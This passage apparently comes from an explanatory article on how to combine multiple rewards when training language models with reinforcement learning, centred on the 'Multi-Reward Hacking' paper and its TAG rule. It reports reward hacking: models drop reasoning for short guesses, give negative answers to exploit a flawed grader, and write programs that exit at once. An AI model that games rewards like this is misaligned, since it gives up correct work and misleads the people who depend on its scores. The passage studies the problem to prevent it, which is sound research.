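The collapse also depended on the setting. Training with the equally weighted sum left accuracy at 54.3% when PPO replaced GRPO, and at 52.5% when GDPO did. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same sum and GRPO. When Yuan and colleagues instead trained chat models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP beat the fixed sum by less than one point.

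The problem returned when the reward components conflicted. In a test where models answered questions and cited sources, a Llama model trained on an equally weighted sum improved its citation score on one dataset from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8.

None of these runs multiplied the reward components. The paper does compare a "multiplicative" version of AMRP with an additive one, and the multiplicative version was more accurate (60.7% against 57.6%). But the versions differ in how they combine the method's three signals to set the weights. Both use a weighted sum as the reward, so the comparison doesn't test multiplying rewards.

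### Short answers and correct answers

The second paper does test products. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models with 1/0 correctness and a second 1/0 reward that was easier to earn. In the main mathematics experiment, the second reward went to any answer under 200 tokens, so the possible outcomes match the four answers A to D. Four of the rules they compared give these totals:

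| Rule | A (correct, short) | B (correct, long) | C (wrong, short) | D (wrong, long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAG | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For scores of 0 and 1, the minimum is the same as the plain product. TAG, short for "Trust-Anchored Gating", is the rule that Li and colleagues propose. With their setting, it is

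$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \times \frac{1 + r_{\text{short}}}{2}$$

This is also a product, with a factor of 1 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones. It gives the four answers the same totals as multiplying correctness (1 or 0) by the concision factor.

The next table shows the results for two Qwen3 models. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, and the last column is the share of the larger model's responses that were both correct and short.

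| Trained on | Solved, 1.7 billion parameters | Average tokens | Solved, 4 billion parameters | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| TAG | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

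Under both sums and the minimum, the larger model stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. TAG scored three to five points lower than training on correctness alone, but shortened the answers by 33% and 44%. MO-GRPO, which standardises each component before adding, also collapsed, as did a method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.

#### Why the sums failed

Li and colleagues explain the failure of the equal sum with a simple model. Suppose a language model can either guess briefly, which always earns the brevity reward, or reason at length, which earns the correctness reward with probability ρ. If no response can earn both, the expected total is 0.5 for guessing and 0.5ρ for reasoning, so guessing scores higher even if reasoning works 90% of the time. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO ends up guessing from any starting point, even when some responses can earn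 both rewards.

The collapse with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 is more troubling, because those weights are supposed to be safe. Correctness outweighs the whole range of the brevity score, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one. Training can therefore fail even when the total reward ranks every response correctly.

This is partly because the outcome is uncertain. Reasoning now has an expected reward of 0.9ρ and guessing has 0.1, so guessing is still better on any problem that the model solves less than 11% of the time.

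GRPO's standardisation makes this worse, because the weight on brevity cancels when all the answers in a group are wrong, as it does when all are right. If two of eight wrong answers are short, they get advantages of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58, whatever the weight. Under TAG, all eight get 0, so they don't change the policy.

Standardisation can't be the whole explanation, because the equal sum also collapsed with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. The main comparison doesn't test whether the sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 avoids collapse under Dr. GRPO.

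#### Why the plain product failed too

The minimum never rewards a short wrong answer, so the argument about guessing does not apply to it. Its average is the share of responses that are both correct and short. For the larger model, that share was 20.5% after training on the minimum and 33.2% after training on TAG. The larger model therefore scored lower on the minimum when trained on it than when trained on TAG.

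Here the agents trained on a plain product got stuck, whereas in Acrobot the agents trained on a sum did. The likely cause is that a long correct solution gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one, so training doesn't reinforce reasoning that the model could later shorten. Instead, it reinforces short guesses that are right by luck. TAG gives a long correct solution 0.5, so the model keeps reasoning while it learns to shorten its solutions.

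The important choice was therefore how to score a long answer. TAG and the minimum are both products, but TAG multiplies a long answer's score by 0.5, while the minimum multiplies it by 0.

#### A deliberately bad second reward

Li and colleagues also replaced the brevity reward with one for negative final answers, which mimics a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

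| Trained on | Solved, 1.7 billion parameters | Negative answers | Solved, 4 billion parameters | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 2.6% | 99.9% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.0% | 99.9% | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 38.7% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| TAG | 49.4% | 3.3% | 63.2% | 4.1% |

The weighted sum worked for the larger model and failed for the smaller one, while the minimum did roughly the reverse. A designer who tested either rule on only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how it would work on the other model. On the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried several weights between 0.1 and 0.5 for the second reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but with every weight the model ended up giving almost only negative answers.

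With the minimum, no response can earn any reward on the 95% of problems whose answer is not negative, so the model learns nothing from them. It can then drift towards answering every problem with a negative number, because doing so never lowers its reward.

The pattern was similar when models wrote programs and the second reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. The smaller model solved 32.5% of the held-out problems when trained on correctness alone, 9.6% with the equal sum and 35.5% with TAG. When the time limit was 3 milliseconds, too short for any correct program to meet, training with the equal sum led to programs that exited immediately and solved no problems. The main program-writing results don't include the minimum or the 0.9 and 0.1 weights.

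#### How far the result carries

This experiment is the best test of the combining rule, because the models, data, components and training budget stayed the same and the gaps are far larger than the noise of about two points that Li and colleagues report. They also found collapses under the equal sum in Llama models and in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

However, the second rewards gave models an unusually strong incentive to sacrifice correctness. The negative-answer reward is deliberately absurd, and the brevity reward drops from its full value to zero at 200 tokens, when models trained on correctness alone needed more than 300. In the GDPO experiments, where the limit was 4,000 tokens, ordinary GRPO reduced accuracy somewhat, but the models kept reasoning.

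TAG also needs one component that clearly takes priority. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each component alone and picking the one that changes the model least. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will move the model far from its usual behaviour. This method picked correctness every time. It is unnecessary when the designer already knows that correctness comes first, and it helps little when two components are equally important, such as a drone's responsiveness and smoothness.
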